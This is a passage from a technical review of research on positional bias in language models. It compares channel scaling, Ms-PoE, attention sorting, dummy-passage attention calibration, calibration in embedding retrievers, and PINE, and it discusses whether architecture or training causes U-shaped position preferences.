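The channel method had a higher average than Ms-PoE on Natural Questions for all seven models that can use both. Ms-PoE requires RoPE, which MPT-30B doesn't use. On key-value retrieval, Ms-PoE did better for three models but reduced Gemma's accuracy to zero and Qwen1.5's to 2.2%.

The comparison favours the channel method because Yu and colleagues chose a channel and a factor for each model, using examples of key-value retrieval, one of the two test tasks. They kept Ms-PoE at its default settings for every model except Mistral-7B, which could not produce normal responses with those settings. Ms-PoE might have done better if it had been tuned for each model. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) also found that Ms-PoE's settings transfer badly, lowering accuracy on StableBeluga-7B by 6.8% when the gold passage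 was at the end.

Scaling the channel takes less time than Ms-PoE. Llama 2 7B took 22 minutes to process 500 key-value prompts with neither method, 32 with channel scaling and 61 with Ms-PoE.

Neither method helps much on ordinary long-text tasks. On LongBench, a collection of 16 such tasks, scaling the channel raised the models' average scores by between 0 and 1.3 points. Scores also barely changed on a test of putting events in chronological order, where the three models tested had started at only 19% to 28%. This is some evidence that the models don't need the channel to understand order, at least in the last token's attention.

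### What the search adds

Yu and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test for five models with parts of the method changed. Leaving out the monotonicity requirement lowered the average for only one of them, Vicuna-13B, from 52.7% to 51.8%. Leaving out the validation loss did more harm, reducing Llama 2 7B to 30.1% and Gemma to 26.5%, both below their scores with no repair. So scaling a channel can lower accuracy even when the channel follows position smoothly.

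Scaling the two best channels instead of one lowered the average for all five models, for example from 40.6% to 37.2% for Llama 2 7B. If each positional channel simply added to the bias, scaling a second one should have helped or made little difference. Applying the scaling to the attention of all tokens raised Llama 2 7B's average to 44.0% but lowered the average for the other four models.

The experiment lacks a comparison with channels unrelated to position. The search tries ten candidate channels with several factors and keeps the combination that works best on 100 examples. The same search over ten arbitrary channels might also improve accuracy, and only the difference between the two results would show how much position matters.

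### Position in other models

No one seems to have published a replication of the single-channel repair, and the tested models date from 2023 and early 2024. Yu and colleagues expect little benefit for newer models such as Qwen2.5, which are already nearly perfect on retrieval tests.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied how position enters attention in versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral-7B. All three use RoPE, which by design responds only to the distance between tokens. The researchers predicted each head's attention from distance alone and then from distance plus the two tokens' absolute positions:

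leakage = variation explained with absolute positions − variation explained by distance alone

The most affected heads had a leakage of 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Random tokens gave almost the same average as natural text in Llama, so the effect doesn't depend on content.

Part of the leakage comes from the softmax. An early token divides its attention among fewer tokens, so each tends to get more. Like a sink outside the passages, this doesn't change the passages' relative weights. The rest comes from position information in the hidden states, which can affect the choice between passages. To estimate this part, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask and measured the leakage that remained. In Mistral, the hidden states' share of the leakage grew from about half in the first layer to between 85% and 90% by layer 25 of 32. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding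 that hidden states carry position into the later layers.

The two studies differ on whether position information is stored in one place. Ruscio and colleagues tried to remove it by deleting the direction that best predicts position, and by switching off the heads that attend most to the sink. They conclude that the signal is hard to localise this way. However, their texts had only 256 tokens, and most of the leakage occurred in the first 25. A channel that matters over thousands of tokens might not be noticeable in texts this short.

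When they replaced the start token's initial vector in Llama with that of a random token, the part of the signal that comes through hidden states fell by 40% for the earliest tokens. Later tokens may partly register their position through what they receive from the start token, as in the 1/i example.

Other researchers have looked for subspaces (groups of directions) instead of single channels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided hidden states into subspaces without specifying what to look for, and labelled one with 32 dimensions as position information. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) copied parts of CodeLlama-13B's hidden states from one prompt to another to study how the model tracks objects, and found that two different mechanisms pass on the objects' order through equivalent subspaces.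 Object order resembles passage order more than token position does, but neither study tested whether its subspace makes a model favour the first or last passage.

### Cause, carrier or handle

Yu and colleagues propose that channels like 213 carry position information from the early layers to the attention of later ones. Their Mistral-7B results support this, since cropping the mask lowers the channel's value and directly lowering the value raises attention. The graded response in Vicuna-7B also suggests it. Channel 213 can't be the original cause of the bias, because its values depend on the mask.

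The accuracy results fit equally well if changing the channel shifts the bias but the channel isn't its source. For both Llama 2 models, the search chose a factor of −1, which reverses the channel. A factor of 0, which removes the channel, should work best if the channel were the main source of the bias. Reversing the channel can offset a preference for early text whatever the source of that preference. Quite different changes also improve retrieval, and they can't all act on a single source of the bias. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) gives each layer its own RoPE scaling and reports an 11.2% gain for Vicuna on key-value retrieval. *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* (Qiang et al., 2025) adjusts attention to the first token and reports gains of up to 3.4% in combination with other methods.

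A direct test of the carrier explanation would crop the mask for the gold pair while holding channel 213 at its original value. If the channel carries the effect, attention to the pair should no longer rise. If attention still rises, either other parts of the hidden state must carry the positional information, or the pair gains attention because it no longer mixes with the strings before it.

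## Estimating positional bias and subtracting it

Scaling a positional channel shifts attention between positions, while calibration first measures how much extra attention each position gets. Researchers put the same text in every position, record the attention it receives in each, and subtract that from the attention to the real passages. With Vicuna-7B, calibration made it much easier to tell from attention which passage held the answer, and the model answered better when that passage was in the middle. But some of the gain may come from a further step that concentrates attention on the passage that seems most relevant. The subtraction would also work whatever caused the bias.

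### Sorting passages by attention

The idea grew out of a simpler method in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023). To build a collection called SynthWiki, Peysakhovich and Lerer had GPT-4 write short biographies of invented people, so that models could not answer questions about them from memory. Each prompt contained the biography that answered the question and many others chosen at random.

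In prompts of 30,000 tokens, or about 180 biographies, three open models based on Llama 2 attended mostly to the last passages, and somewhat more to the first passages than to the middle ones. But they attended much more to the passage with the answer than to a distractor in the same position.

Attention sorting uses this difference. The model processes the prompt and begins its answer. The method then sorts the passages by the attention they received, with the highest last, and the model starts again. One round may not be enough. In the bridge prompt, passage 3 might get more attention than passage 4 but less than passage 5, which benefits from being last. The first sort moves passage 3 to fourth place, where it gets more attention than before, and the second sort can then move it to the end.

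With 30,000 tokens, sorting raised a model fine-tuned for long-context questions to the level of Claude 2 and more than doubled the accuracy of the other two models. The fine-tuned model gained little after the second sort, but the others were still improving at the fifth.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that sorting might work less well with real search results, because related distractors also attract attention. In a footnote, they suggested instead estimating the bias at each position and correcting for it, which would make repeated sorting unnecessary. But they doubted that one estimate would hold across tasks, or even across questions within a task.

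### Relevance plus place

Hsieh and colleagues developed a correction of this kind. They assume that attention to a passage rises with both its relevance and the bias of its position. This implies that if one passage gets more attention in position 1 than in position 10, any other passage should too. It also implies that if passage A gets more attention than passage B in one position, it should do so in any other.

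They checked both conditions with Vicuna-7B on 100 questions with 20 passages each. The first held in 83% of comparisons and the second in 72%. Both figures would be about 50% if place and relevance had no consistent effect. But in more than a quarter of the comparisons, moving two passages to a different place changed which of them got more attention, so relevance and place don't fully explain how much attention a passage gets.

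The simplest formula that meets both conditions is a sum:

attention to passage x in place k = relevance of x + bias of place k + noise

If this is correct, the difference in attention between two passages should be the same at every position. Hsieh and colleagues computed these differences at pairs of positions and found a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the differences had the same order at both positions.

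### The dummy passage

Attention to a real passage mixes relevance and bias. To separate them, Hsieh and colleagues use a dummy passage, a fixed text that they move through all the places:

attention to dummy in place k = relevance of dummy + bias of place k + noise

Subtracting this from the attention to a real passage in the same place removes the bias:

calibrated attention to x = attention to x in place k − attention to dummy in place k ≈ relevance of x − relevance of dummy

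The dummy's relevance is assumed to be the same in every position, so it doesn't affect how the real passages rank. Measuring the bias takes one extra forward pass (one run of a prompt through the model) per position, or 20 passes for 20 passages.

To improve answers, the method also has to change the attention weights. It first converts calibrated attention into shares with a softmax:

share of passage k = exp(calibrated attentionₖ / t) / Σₘ exp(calibrated attentionₘ / t)

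It then rescales the weights of the tokens in each passage to match:

new weight = old weight × (share of passage k / old attention to passage k) × C

The constant C keeps the total attention to all passages unchanged. The temperature t controls how much the shares differ, and a lower value gives the top passage a larger share. Hsieh and colleagues set t to 0.00005.

The table shows an invented example with three passages of equal length. Attention is in units of 0.0001, so t is 0.5.

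| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the real passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Attention to the dummy in its place | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Share before calibration | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.350 |
| Share after calibration | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Passage 2 initially gets the least attention, but its attention exceeds the dummy's by the widest margin. Dividing the calibrated values by 0.5 gives 0.6, 2.4 and 0.6, whose exponentials are 1.82, 11.02 and 1.82. After rescaling, each token in passage 2 has 2.7 times its old weight, and each token in the other passages has about a third of its old weight.

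Hsieh and colleagues rescaled the weights in every head of the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. Changing earlier layers could make the output unstable.

### Finding the gold passage

Calibrated attention can also rank passages without changing the model's answer. Hsieh and colleagues put the gold passage in the middle and counted how often each method ranked it among the top three:

| Ranking method | 10 passages | 20 passages |
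|---|---|---|
| Attention without calibration | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model whether the passage is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the question given the passage | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

A random ranking would score 0.30 and 0.15, so uncalibrated attention was only slightly better than chance. Calibration more than tripled the score with 20 passages, so the attention weights must contain information about relevance even when the gold passage is in the middle. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply fails to recognise the passage, and suggests that its errors come at least partly from how it weights the passages.

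However, the ranking result doesn't show how much positional attention affects the answer. Subtracting the dummy passage's attention removes the contribution of heads that respond only to position from the average. This makes the heads that respond to the question easier to see, but the model might already have been using them to answer.

### Effects on the answers

Hsieh and colleagues therefore also tested whether the new weights improved the answers of Vicuna-7B and Tulu 2 7B, another model based on Llama 2. They used Natural Questions, where the distractors are related to the question, and SynthWiki, where they are random. These are the percentages of correct answers with 20 passages, before and after calibration:

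| Model and questions | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last | Average | Average with attention sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 56.6 → 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 46.3 → 53.9 | 44.6 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 52.5 → 59.3 | 57.8 |
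| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 78.8 → 84.5 | 94.2 |

Calibration lowered accuracy in only two of 24 comparisons, counting the tests with ten passages. Both were for Vicuna on Natural Questions with the gold passage first, the position this model favours most. Accuracy rose by 5 to 15 points when the gold passage was in the middle.

Attention sorting did better on average in five of the eight combinations of model, question set and prompt length. But it did worse than no correction for Tulu on Natural Questions with 20 passages. Related distractors could explain this, but on the same questions sorting helped Vicuna more than calibration did.

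The two approaches can also be used together. Hsieh and colleagues reordered the passages by how probable each made the question, then calibrated the attention. Adding calibration raised accuracy over reordering alone in all eight combinations, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. But on Natural Questions with 20 passages, Tulu was more accurate with calibration alone (53.9%) than with both (47.3%).

### Removing bias or concentrating attention

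Over the eight combinations, calibration raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points with the gold passage first, 8.3 points with it in the middle and 6.2 points with it at the end. If calibration only removed the advantage of favoured positions, accuracy should have fallen somewhat when the gold passage was in one of them. On Natural Questions with 20 passages, Tulu gained 14.9 points with the gold passage at the end, almost twice its gain with the passage in the middle.

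The softmax is a likely reason. In the three-passage example, replacing each place's bias with the average bias would raise passage 2's share only from 0.275 to 0.41. The low temperature accounts for the rest of the increase to 0.75. Concentrating attention on the right passage could help a model wherever that passage is, and even if positional bias did not cause the model's errors. Testing the subtraction without the low temperature would show how much of the gain comes from removing the bias.

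The subtraction still matters because it determines which passage benefits. Without it, the same softmax would give a share of 0.53 to passage 1 and only 0.11 to passage 2. So the answer results are better evidence for the causal claim than a correlation between attention and errors would be, but they don't show how many errors the bias caused.

Calibration also did not make accuracy equal across positions. Tulu still scored 21 points higher on SynthWiki with the gold passage last than in the middle. For Vicuna on SynthWiki, the gap between the best and worst positions grew slightly, from 16.6 to 17.6 points. The additive formula is approximate, so some bias probably remains in the attention weights. The method also leaves the first 16 layers unchanged, and these may already have encoded position in the hidden states.

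Instructions in the prompt can also change which passage a model attends to. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024), in *Attention Instruction*, gave five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three passages and told them which one contained the answer. Naming the gold passage by its number raised Llama 2's accuracy by 4 to 10 points, but naming a wrong one could lower it by 25 points. In Mistral-7B, attention to the named passage rose whether or not it contained the answer. Instructions that referred to the "beginning", "midsection" or "tail" of unlabelled passages had little effect.

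Here attention and answers change together in both directions, as expected if attention determines the answer. But the instruction also includes a claim about where the answer is, which might affect the model's output in ways that don't depend on the attention weights. Changing the weights directly is therefore a cleaner test.

### Why subtraction doesn't reveal the source

Even if biased attention does cause wrong answers, calibration can't identify what biased the attention. If the positional encoding lowers the scores of distant tokens, it also lowers the dummy's score when the dummy is distant. If the causal mask or a positional channel increases attention to early positions, the dummy also receives more attention there. If the first token of passage 1 acts as an attention sink, the first token of a dummy in that position should do the same. In each case, subtracting the dummy's attention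 removes at least part of the effect. Hsieh and colleagues leave the root cause open, listing training data, architecture and optimisation as possibilities.

The mathematical form of the bias might indicate its cause. A bonus or penalty added to attention scores before the softmax, like ALiBi's, should multiply the attention to any passage in a given position by roughly the same factor. Heads that attend to a position regardless of its content would instead add a roughly fixed amount to the attention averaged over heads.

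These two kinds of bias lead to different predictions. In the three-passage example, the dummy gets 2.7 in place 1 and 1.0 in place 2, and passage 2 gets 2.2 in place 2. If passage 2 is moved to place 1, it should get 2.2 + 1.7 = 3.9 if that place adds a fixed amount of attention, or 2.2 × 2.7 ≈ 5.9 if it multiplies attention.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried a multiplicative version by applying their additive formula to the logarithm of attention. The rank correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the additive version, a difference too small to favour either. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because the average over all heads can combine additive and multiplicative bias.

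### Changing the question instead of the passage

Moving a dummy through 20 places is slow. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) leave the passages where they are and replace the question with "N/A" in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They subtract the attention each token gets with this empty question from the attention it gets with the real one, then add up the differences within each passage. In the bridge prompt, passage 1 would keep only the extra attention it gets because someone asked who designed the bridge.

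Because the question comes last, the model can reuse the passages' keys and values for both the real question and the empty one, so calibration adds only about 30% overhead. Calibration also corrects for biases other than position. For example, the model attended strongly to punctuation even when given the empty question, and subtracting that attention prevents a passage from ranking higher because of its commas and full stops.

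The empty question is useful for ranking search results, the purpose of this method, but less useful for studying positional bias. A passage may attract attention under the empty question because of its position, its punctuation or something else in its wording. A dummy passage isolates the effect of position better because its wording stays fixed.

### Calibration in search models

Positional bias can also affect which passages reach the language model. Many search systems use an embedding model to turn each text into a single vector, which they compare with the question's vector. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and tested them in every order. The document's vector best represented whichever article came first.

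In one of their two models, the vector comes from a special token at the start of the text. This token attended most to the early part of the document, though its attention only partly matched how well each article was represented. Schuhmacher and colleagues therefore divided the text into blocks (of 128 tokens, for example) and gave every block the same total attention from the special token, while keeping the relative weights of the tokens within each block. The method takes two forward passes, however many blocks there are.

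Equal attention is a reasonable target here because the model processes the document before anyone asks a question. It would be a poor target for the bridge prompt, in which passage 3 should get more attention than the rest.

Even for search, full equalisation can go too far. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, added a strength λ between 0 and 1:

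new weight = λ × equalised weight + (1 − λ) × original weight

They tested it on questions about the beginning, middle or end of a text. The table shows results for the embedding model BGE-M3 with calibration in half of its layers. The score, nDCG@10, has a maximum of 100 and is higher when the right text is closer to the top of the first ten search results.

| Calibration | Beginning | Middle | End |
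|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| Half strength | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| Full strength | 77.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Full strength, with the special token's attention to itself set to 0.3 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 69.3 |

At half strength, the middle and end gained more than the beginning lost. At full strength, the beginning lost over 11 points and the end gained only about 5.

The last row shows that calibration can do harm by disturbing something like an attention sink. The special token gives part of its attention to itself, and the first three rows leave that part unchanged. In the middle layers of another model, GTE, this share was 80% to 89%. Reducing it from 85% to one sixth would multiply all the other weights by 5.6, far outside their normal range. The method of Hsieh and colleagues avoids this problem for sinks outside the passages because it keeps the total attention to the passages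 constant.

Michail and colleagues then used half strength, without further adjustment, on a benchmark with ten languages and 31 subject areas. For both models they tested, results depended less on position at every text length. Changes in overall search quality ranged from −0.1 to +2.3 points. One setting can therefore work across many kinds of text, at least in embedding models.

These experiments also illustrate why we can learn little about the source of the bias from a successful correction. BGE-M3 and GTE have no causal mask, so their tokens can attend in both directions, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B has a causal mask and takes its vector from the last token. All three did best on questions about the beginning of a text, and calibration made their performance more even across positions.

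### When attention is right and the answer is wrong

Changing attention may not remove the bias if position also affects how the model turns attention into an answer. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in models that choose which of several numbered images matches a caption. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision-8B chose the seventh 49% of the time and never chose the fourth. In five examples with four images, the model attended most to the fourth, which was correct, but gave the highest probability to "3".

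To correct the attention, Xian and colleagues took five examples and rotated the order of the images so that the correct one appeared in every position. They averaged the attention to each position and subtracted the logarithm of this average from the logarithm of the attention in new examples. This is the multiplicative form of calibration. It needs no dummy because every image in the five examples appears in every position.

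They tested the correction on sets of four similar-looking images:

| How the image was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 49.6% |
| Most attention | 42.4% |
| Most attention after calibration | 64.4% |
| Full method | 71.1% |

The full method also corrects the answer probabilities. A single fixed correction would not work because the model's preference for each number depended on the correct image's position. The method uses calibrated attention to estimate that position, then corrects for the bias expected there.

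Suppose calibrated attention gives image 4 a 0.8 probability of being correct and image 3 a 0.2 probability. The model's bias towards answering "3" is 0.6 when image 4 is correct and 0.3 when image 3 is correct, so its expected bias towards "3" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Suppose also that its expected bias towards "4" is 0.12, and that it gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.3. Dividing each probability by the corresponding bias gives 0.93 for "3" and 2.5 for "4", so the answer changes from "3" to "4".

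Xian and colleagues conclude that these models often attend to the right image but name the wrong one. Their results only partly support this. On the similar-looking images, uncalibrated attention identified the right image less often than the model's answers did, so attention was biased as well. Naming an image by its number also differs from copying a name out of a passage, since a model may be biased toward certain numbers. The results show that attention and answers can have separate positional biases, and that calibrating attention alone may leave the bias in answers.

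They also tested whether the corrections transfer. With four random images, accuracy was 98.7% when the five examples came from the same photo collection as the test and 97.8% when they came from another. But corrections estimated on random images gave only 65.9% on the similar-looking ones, instead of 71.1%. These results partly support Peysakhovich and Lerer's doubts about general estimates.

### Estimating the bias from a single prompt

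In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) estimate the bias from the prompt itself, without a dummy or a set of examples. They study models that receive an image with retrieved text, such as a chest X-ray with five radiology reports. Their method compares the average attention score of the first fifth of the text with the average for the whole text. If the first fifth's average is higher, the method subtracts a penalty that is largest at the first token and falls to zero in the middle. It does the same for the last fifth.

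If the first fifth averages 3 and the whole text averages 2, the first token loses about 1 point and a token a quarter of the way through loses 0.25. The weakness of this method is that scores at the beginning may be high because the text there is relevant. If passage 3 of the bridge prompt stood first, the model might attend to it because it names the designer, and the method would still treat the excess as bias. A dummy passage makes it possible to distinguish relevance from positional bias.

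The method also restores attention to the image, which retrieved text tends to reduce. Together, the two changes raised MedGemma-4B's score on chest X-rays from 66.3% to 68.3% when the correct report was in the middle. When Jung and Wang tested the parts separately, the positional penalty helped correct some wrong answers, but it did less than the image correction to stop retrieved text from turning right answers into wrong ones. The overall gain therefore can't be credited to removing positional bias alone.

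### Newer language models

Vicuna and Tulu date from 2023, and published tests of the dummy-passage method on newer text generators are hard to find. Some newer models have a bias that the method might correct. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about an image, with ten retrieved passages. On two sets of questions, all three models scored 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. Accuracy with the gold passage in the middle was usually about as low as with it last.

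The gap was at least as large in the three combinations of model and question set that Liu, Gu and colleagues repeated without images, so the images did not cause it. On Natural Questions, which has no images, the gap was 5 to 7 points.

In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the first passage even when it was the distractor that the search system had ranked lowest. The gold passage came last, and the highest-ranked distractor came just before it. Among the wrong answers that came from distractors, 73 matched the first passage and 7 matched the highest-ranked distractor.

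A dummy passage could measure this bias as easily as a U-shaped bias, because the method doesn't assume any particular shape. Liu, Gu and colleagues suggest Hsieh and colleagues' calibration as a possible remedy but have not tested it. Vicuna's results on Natural Questions show the likely drawback for a model that strongly favours the first passage. With 20 passages, calibration raised Vicuna's score by 8.9 points when the gold passage was in the middle and lowered it by 5.5 when the gold passage was first. If the gold passage were always in one of these two places, calibration would raise the average score only if the gold passage came first in fewer than about 62% of prompts, and a good search system tries to put it first as often as possible.

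## Tests that separate architecture from training

Calibration can reduce position bias without identifying its cause. Researchers have looked for the cause by changing a model's architecture while keeping its trained weights, or by keeping the architecture and changing the training. One architectural change makes a model give the same answer regardless of passage order, but doesn't make its answers to retrieval questions more accurate on average. In training experiments, the same architecture can learn to favour the beginning of a prompt, the end or both, and some extra training can remove most of a model's preference.

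### What the order argument leaves open

If Wang and colleagues are right that passage order can affect the computation only through the causal mask and the positional encoding, removing both would remove every order effect. But the mask and encoding don't determine on their own which passages a model favours. RoPE rotates queries and keys produced by trained matrices, so a head can learn to favour almost any distance between tokens. The mask lets later tokens attend to "Calder" in passage 1, but the weights determine how much attention they give it. Two models with the same mask and encoding could therefore favour opposite ends of the prompt.

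Chowdhury found a U-shaped influence curve in networks with random weights, so the architecture favors the beginning and end of the input even before training. Training might strengthen, cancel or reverse that initial bias.

### Cutting the attention between passages

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two devices in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model 20 passages, varied the position of the gold passage, and ran each prompt both normally and with attention between passages blocked. In the blocked runs, tokens after the passages could still attend to all of them, and RoPE stayed in place.

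In the second run, "Lindqvist" can attend to the same words wherever passage 3 is placed, so the mask no longer affects the positions differently. Moving the passage changes only its distance from the text before and after the list, so any remaining effect of order must come from RoPE. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to the mask.

Without attention between passages, accuracy generally rose as the gold passage moved towards the end. Restoring that attention generally helped more when the gold passage came early. The researchers conclude that the mask biases the model towards distant text and RoPE biases it towards nearby text. They saw a similar pattern in Llama 3 70B.

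The conclusion about RoPE follows from the design of the test, at least for these models, but the conclusion about the mask is less certain. Attention between passages also uses RoPE, so the difference between the runs combines the effects of the mask and RoPE. The models were also never trained without attention between passages, and the harm from an unfamiliar mask could itself vary with position.

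The same paper has results for a second task, in which the model reads two responses and picks the better one. These are the accuracies on pairs of solutions to maths and programming problems:

| Model | Attention between responses | Better response first | Better response second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | removed | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
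| Qwen1.5-7B | removed | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Llama's results fit the proposed division of roles. It favours the first response by 14 points with normal attention, and the second by 23 points when attention between the responses is removed. Qwen1.5's results don't fit, because removing that attention more than doubles its preference for the first response, from 8 to 17 points, when RoPE should be pulling it towards the second. Part of Qwen's preference may come from a tendency to answer "A", the label of the first response. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "RoPE favours nearby text" as a rule for all trained models.

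### How PINE makes order irrelevant

Wang and colleagues then built PINE (position-invariant inference), a method whose output cannot depend on passage order. It needs no training and changes both the causal attention mask and the position encoding.

First, PINE lets every passage attend to every other passage, so no passage has access to more text than another. It keeps the causal mask within each passage because word order affects meaning.

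The positional encoding still needs position numbers, and PINE can't take them from the prompt. It assigns them by importance instead, using queries and keys before RoPE rotates them:

importance of passage b to passage a = (1 / N_b) × Σᵢ Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), summing over tokens i in a and j in b

N_b is the number of tokens in passage b. Without this division, longer passages would count as more important, a problem the researchers encountered in early tests.

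When PINE computes attention for a token in a passage, it treats that passage as the last in the list, because in training a query always came after the keys it could attend to. It orders the other passages by importance, with the most important nearest. For tokens after the passages, such as those of the answer, it ranks all the passages in the same way. Suppose that for one head the final token's importance scores are 0.05 for passage 3, 0.04 for passage 1 and less for the rest. RoPE then treats passage 3 as the closest and passage 1 as the next closest, wherever they are in the prompt. The text stays in its original order, and the ranking can differ between heads, layers and tokens.

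The proof goes layer by layer. A token's starting vector doesn't depend on passage order. If the hidden states entering a layer are independent of order, so are the queries, keys and values, the importance scores, and the position numbers based on those scores. The new mask treats all passages alike, so the attention output is also the same in every order. Feed-forward networks and layer normalisation process each token separately, so they can't make the result depend on order. The hidden states entering the next layer are therefore independent of order too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the answer. The proof requires the change to be made in every layer and head, and for every token.

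PINE still favors some passages over others. For each attention head, it assigns the nearest position to the passage that ranks highest in importance for that head. If that is the passage about Ines Calder, the model may answer "Ines Calder" in all 120 orders of the five passages.

### Whether the answers get better

A model that answers a question correctly in two of five passage orders averages 40% on that question. A method that gives the same answer in all five orders scores either 0% or 100%. Accuracy therefore rises only if that single answer is right more often than the model's original answers were across the orders.

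Wang and colleagues found little change on questions with retrieved passages. PINE scored 1.2 points higher than Llama 3 70B's normal average with 10 passages and 2.0 points lower with 20. PINE does protect against the worst positions, where the normal model's accuracy falls well below its average. The researchers suspect the importance scores become less reliable when there are many passages to rank.

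Without the new position numbers, PINE still depends somewhat on passage order. The full method scored only 0.3 points higher than this version on average, and 1.5 points higher with 20 passages. Giving the most important passage the most distant position worked worse than giving it the nearest.

An older method, parallel context windows, removes order dependence by blocking attention between passages and giving them all the same position numbers. It did much worse than PINE on these questions, so removing order dependence can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

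For choosing between two responses, Wang and colleagues report larger gains, often of 8 to 10 points on the maths and programming pairs. They compare PINE with a run in which the order of the two responses was random. The table adds the midpoint between the two fixed orders, which is roughly what a random order should score:

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Random order, as reported | PINE |
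|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

For three of the five models, the reported score for random order is lower than for either fixed order, which is hard to explain. Measured against the midpoint of the two fixed-order scores, PINE's gain for Llama 3 8B shrinks from 8.1 points to 0.2, and Qwen1.5-72B loses almost 7 points. The other three models still gain between 3 and 7 points. So removing order dependence sometimes raises accuracy, but by less than the paper's comparison suggests.

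With unoptimised code, PINE took about twice as long as normal processing for two responses and about eight times as long for 20 passages. It needed little extra memory.

### Training data that favours a position

PINE keeps the weights and changes the architecture. Wu and colleagues instead kept the design of the small networks they had used to study depth and varied the training data. The item that matched the query was always first, always in the middle, always last, or equally often first and last, depending on the training set. The test items came from new categories, so a network could not rely on categories it had memorised.

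Networks with a positional encoding could learn to favour any of these positions, including the middle. Only data that favoured both ends led to a U-shape, with accuracy slightly better at the beginning than at the end. These networks learned to favour both ends even without a causal mask, so the mask isn't necessary for that preference.

This experiment is evidence about where the bias comes from, because the researchers trained the networks from scratch and changed only the data. It shows that training can create a U-shape, but not that it did so in language models. The networks had only attention layers followed by a small classifier. The matching item in the two-ended data was never in the middle, which is surely more extreme than ordinary text. Wu and colleagues mention that writers often put important information at the beginning and end, but say that the positional bias of natural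 language remains unclear.

### A U-shape without data that favours the beginning

Salvatore and colleagues got a U-shape from training data with a milder positional skew. Neither their full-list recall task nor their task of recalling only the last one to seven words favours the beginning of the list. The first gives every position the same importance. The second always requires the last word, but requires the seventh from the end in only about one case in seven.

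When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on both tasks together, recall of the full list became U-shaped. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters still recalled nearly everything, but it now started its answers from either end of the list. The training data clearly explains the better recall of late words but not of early words, which the researchers attribute to the architecture, in particular to reading the list in order and to attention sinks.

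This fits the recurrent network's preference for early words and the absence of that preference in T5, which could attend in both directions. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its attention mask.

Full-list recall may also exaggerate the role of the beginning. The models tended to start at the front of the list and move forward, even though they could list the words in any order and the training answers were shuffled. Working through the list in order is a convenient way to avoid leaving anything out, so it needn't mean that early words are easier to find.

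A second experiment removes this freedom. The models saw a list of 64 symbols, then a short stretch of it followed by blanks, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. When the stretches came equally from all parts of the list, or mostly from the end, accuracy was close to its maximum. When training combined the two, the GPT-2 models showed a clear U-shape and the Llama model a much weaker one.

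This makes it plausible that training causes the advantage at the end and architecture causes the one at the beginning. But the model trained equally on all positions reached near-perfect accuracy, which could mean either that it had no advantage for early symbols or that accuracy was too high for one to show. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the architecture favours the beginning by itself or only when the model also has to learn to favour the end. It also doesn't include anything that looks relevant but is wrong, like passage 1 of the bridge prompt.

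### Different models and languages

Trained language models with similar architectures also differ in which positions they favour. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have a causal mask and RoPE. They asked 2,000 questions in each of five languages, with one relevant passage among randomly chosen ones. These are the accuracies for prompts without any hints about which passage is relevant:

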